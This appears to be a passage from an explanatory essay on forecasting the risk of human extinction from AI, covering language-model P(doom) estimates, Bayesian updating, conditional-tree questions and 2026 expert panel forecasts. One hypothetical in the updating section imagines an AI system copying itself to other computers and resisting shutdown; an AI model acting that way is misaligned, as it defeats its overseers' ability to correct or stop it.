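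A large group can produce a very precise average of a mistaken belief. In the tournament, the confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes was narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower end. This interval shows how well the survey measured the opinion of a typical superforecaster. It would be just as narrow if every superforecaster were wrong by a factor of 100.

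When 241 language models answered AI Impacts' general extinction question in November 2026, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers' answers varied five times as much, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. If the models' errors were independent, their average would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, which would make it by far the most precise estimate of P(doom) ever produced.

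But the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and developers train them in similar ways to give acceptable answers, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates. Julian Kauk, who carried out the study, also thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their answers are becoming more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones.

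More expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple repetition of published estimates doesn't explain this pattern. The more expensive models may assess the danger more accurately, or their answers may reflect more of the writing of people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates to see whether they still give similar numbers. Until someone does this, a language model's estimate of 10% adds almost no evidence beyond the surveys it may have been trained on.

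### How far can near-term evidence move an estimate?

Forecasters could also wait for events that are more likely if AI is going to cause human extinction than if it isn't. Suppose an AI system copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down, and we think this is three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. We should then triple our estimate of the odds of extinction.

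| Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |

Someone at 1% and someone at 50% started 49 percentage points apart and are now 72 apart, although they saw the same event and drew the same conclusion from it. In the institute's 2023 project, the sceptical and worried groups ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, as the table shows. Bringing the sceptics up to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. People who agree about the strength of each piece of evidence always keep the same ratio between their odds, and they come closer together in percentage points only when the evidence makes both of them nearly certain.

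Sceptics and worried people can converge faster if they disagree about what to expect. If a sceptic is sure that AI systems will never resist shutdown and a worried person is sure that they will, one of them will turn out to be wrong. However, the 2023 project found that the two groups usually cared about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative the best questions were with two examples. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might name an event with a 20% chance of happening, then lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Someone at 1% might name another event, also with a 20% chance, then raise the estimate to 3.4% if it happens and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause an existential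 catastrophe.

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question scores low if the event would change minds but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change nobody's mind.

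Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems will seriously harm people's rights in some country by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Knowing the answer would be only 3.6% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction. For the best question from the websites, the figure was 0.3%. These figures are rough because only eight people judged the questions. Most of the eight were sceptical about AI risk.

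Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer events too. They accept that someone who has often predicted AI milestones correctly will probably keep doing so, provided the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

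### Forecasts from 2026

Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked the panel, superforecasters and members of the public about large-scale harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

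The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Most expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

Such an event could hardly settle the argument about extinction. Someone who considers an event 70% likely can't consistently let its occurrence raise another estimate by more than a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance could therefore go no higher than 0.54%. Their estimate would change more if the event didn't happen.

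The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
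| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two scenarios and an expert thought them equally likely, the expert's estimate for 2100 would be 6%, and by the end of 2030 it would move to either 2% or 10%. This effect is much larger than in the 2023 project, where progress in many particular AI abilities did little to change either side's mind. But the rapid scenario is far more dramatic than a new record on a test, and the two projects involved different people. The experts' 10% for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that the 2022 tournament's AI experts gave without any condition, so the choice of experts may matter as much as the scenario.

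The difference between 2% and 10% also may not measure the harm that rapid progress would cause. Karger and colleagues give an example from the pandemic. Forecasters who expect governments to require masks only when many people are dying may predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if they believe that masks save lives. Similarly, a world with rapid progress might also have fierce competition between countries, which would be dangerous in itself.

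The problem is worse for policies meant to reduce the risk. Governments might agree to pause AI development only after a frightening accident, so a forecaster could reasonably give a higher probability of doom with a pause than without one. Karger and colleagues recommend asking people to imagine that the policy starts immediately and that nothing else about the world is different. The answers would then show what forecasters think a pause would do. But nobody could check both the forecast with a pause and the forecast without one, because only one of those futures will happen.
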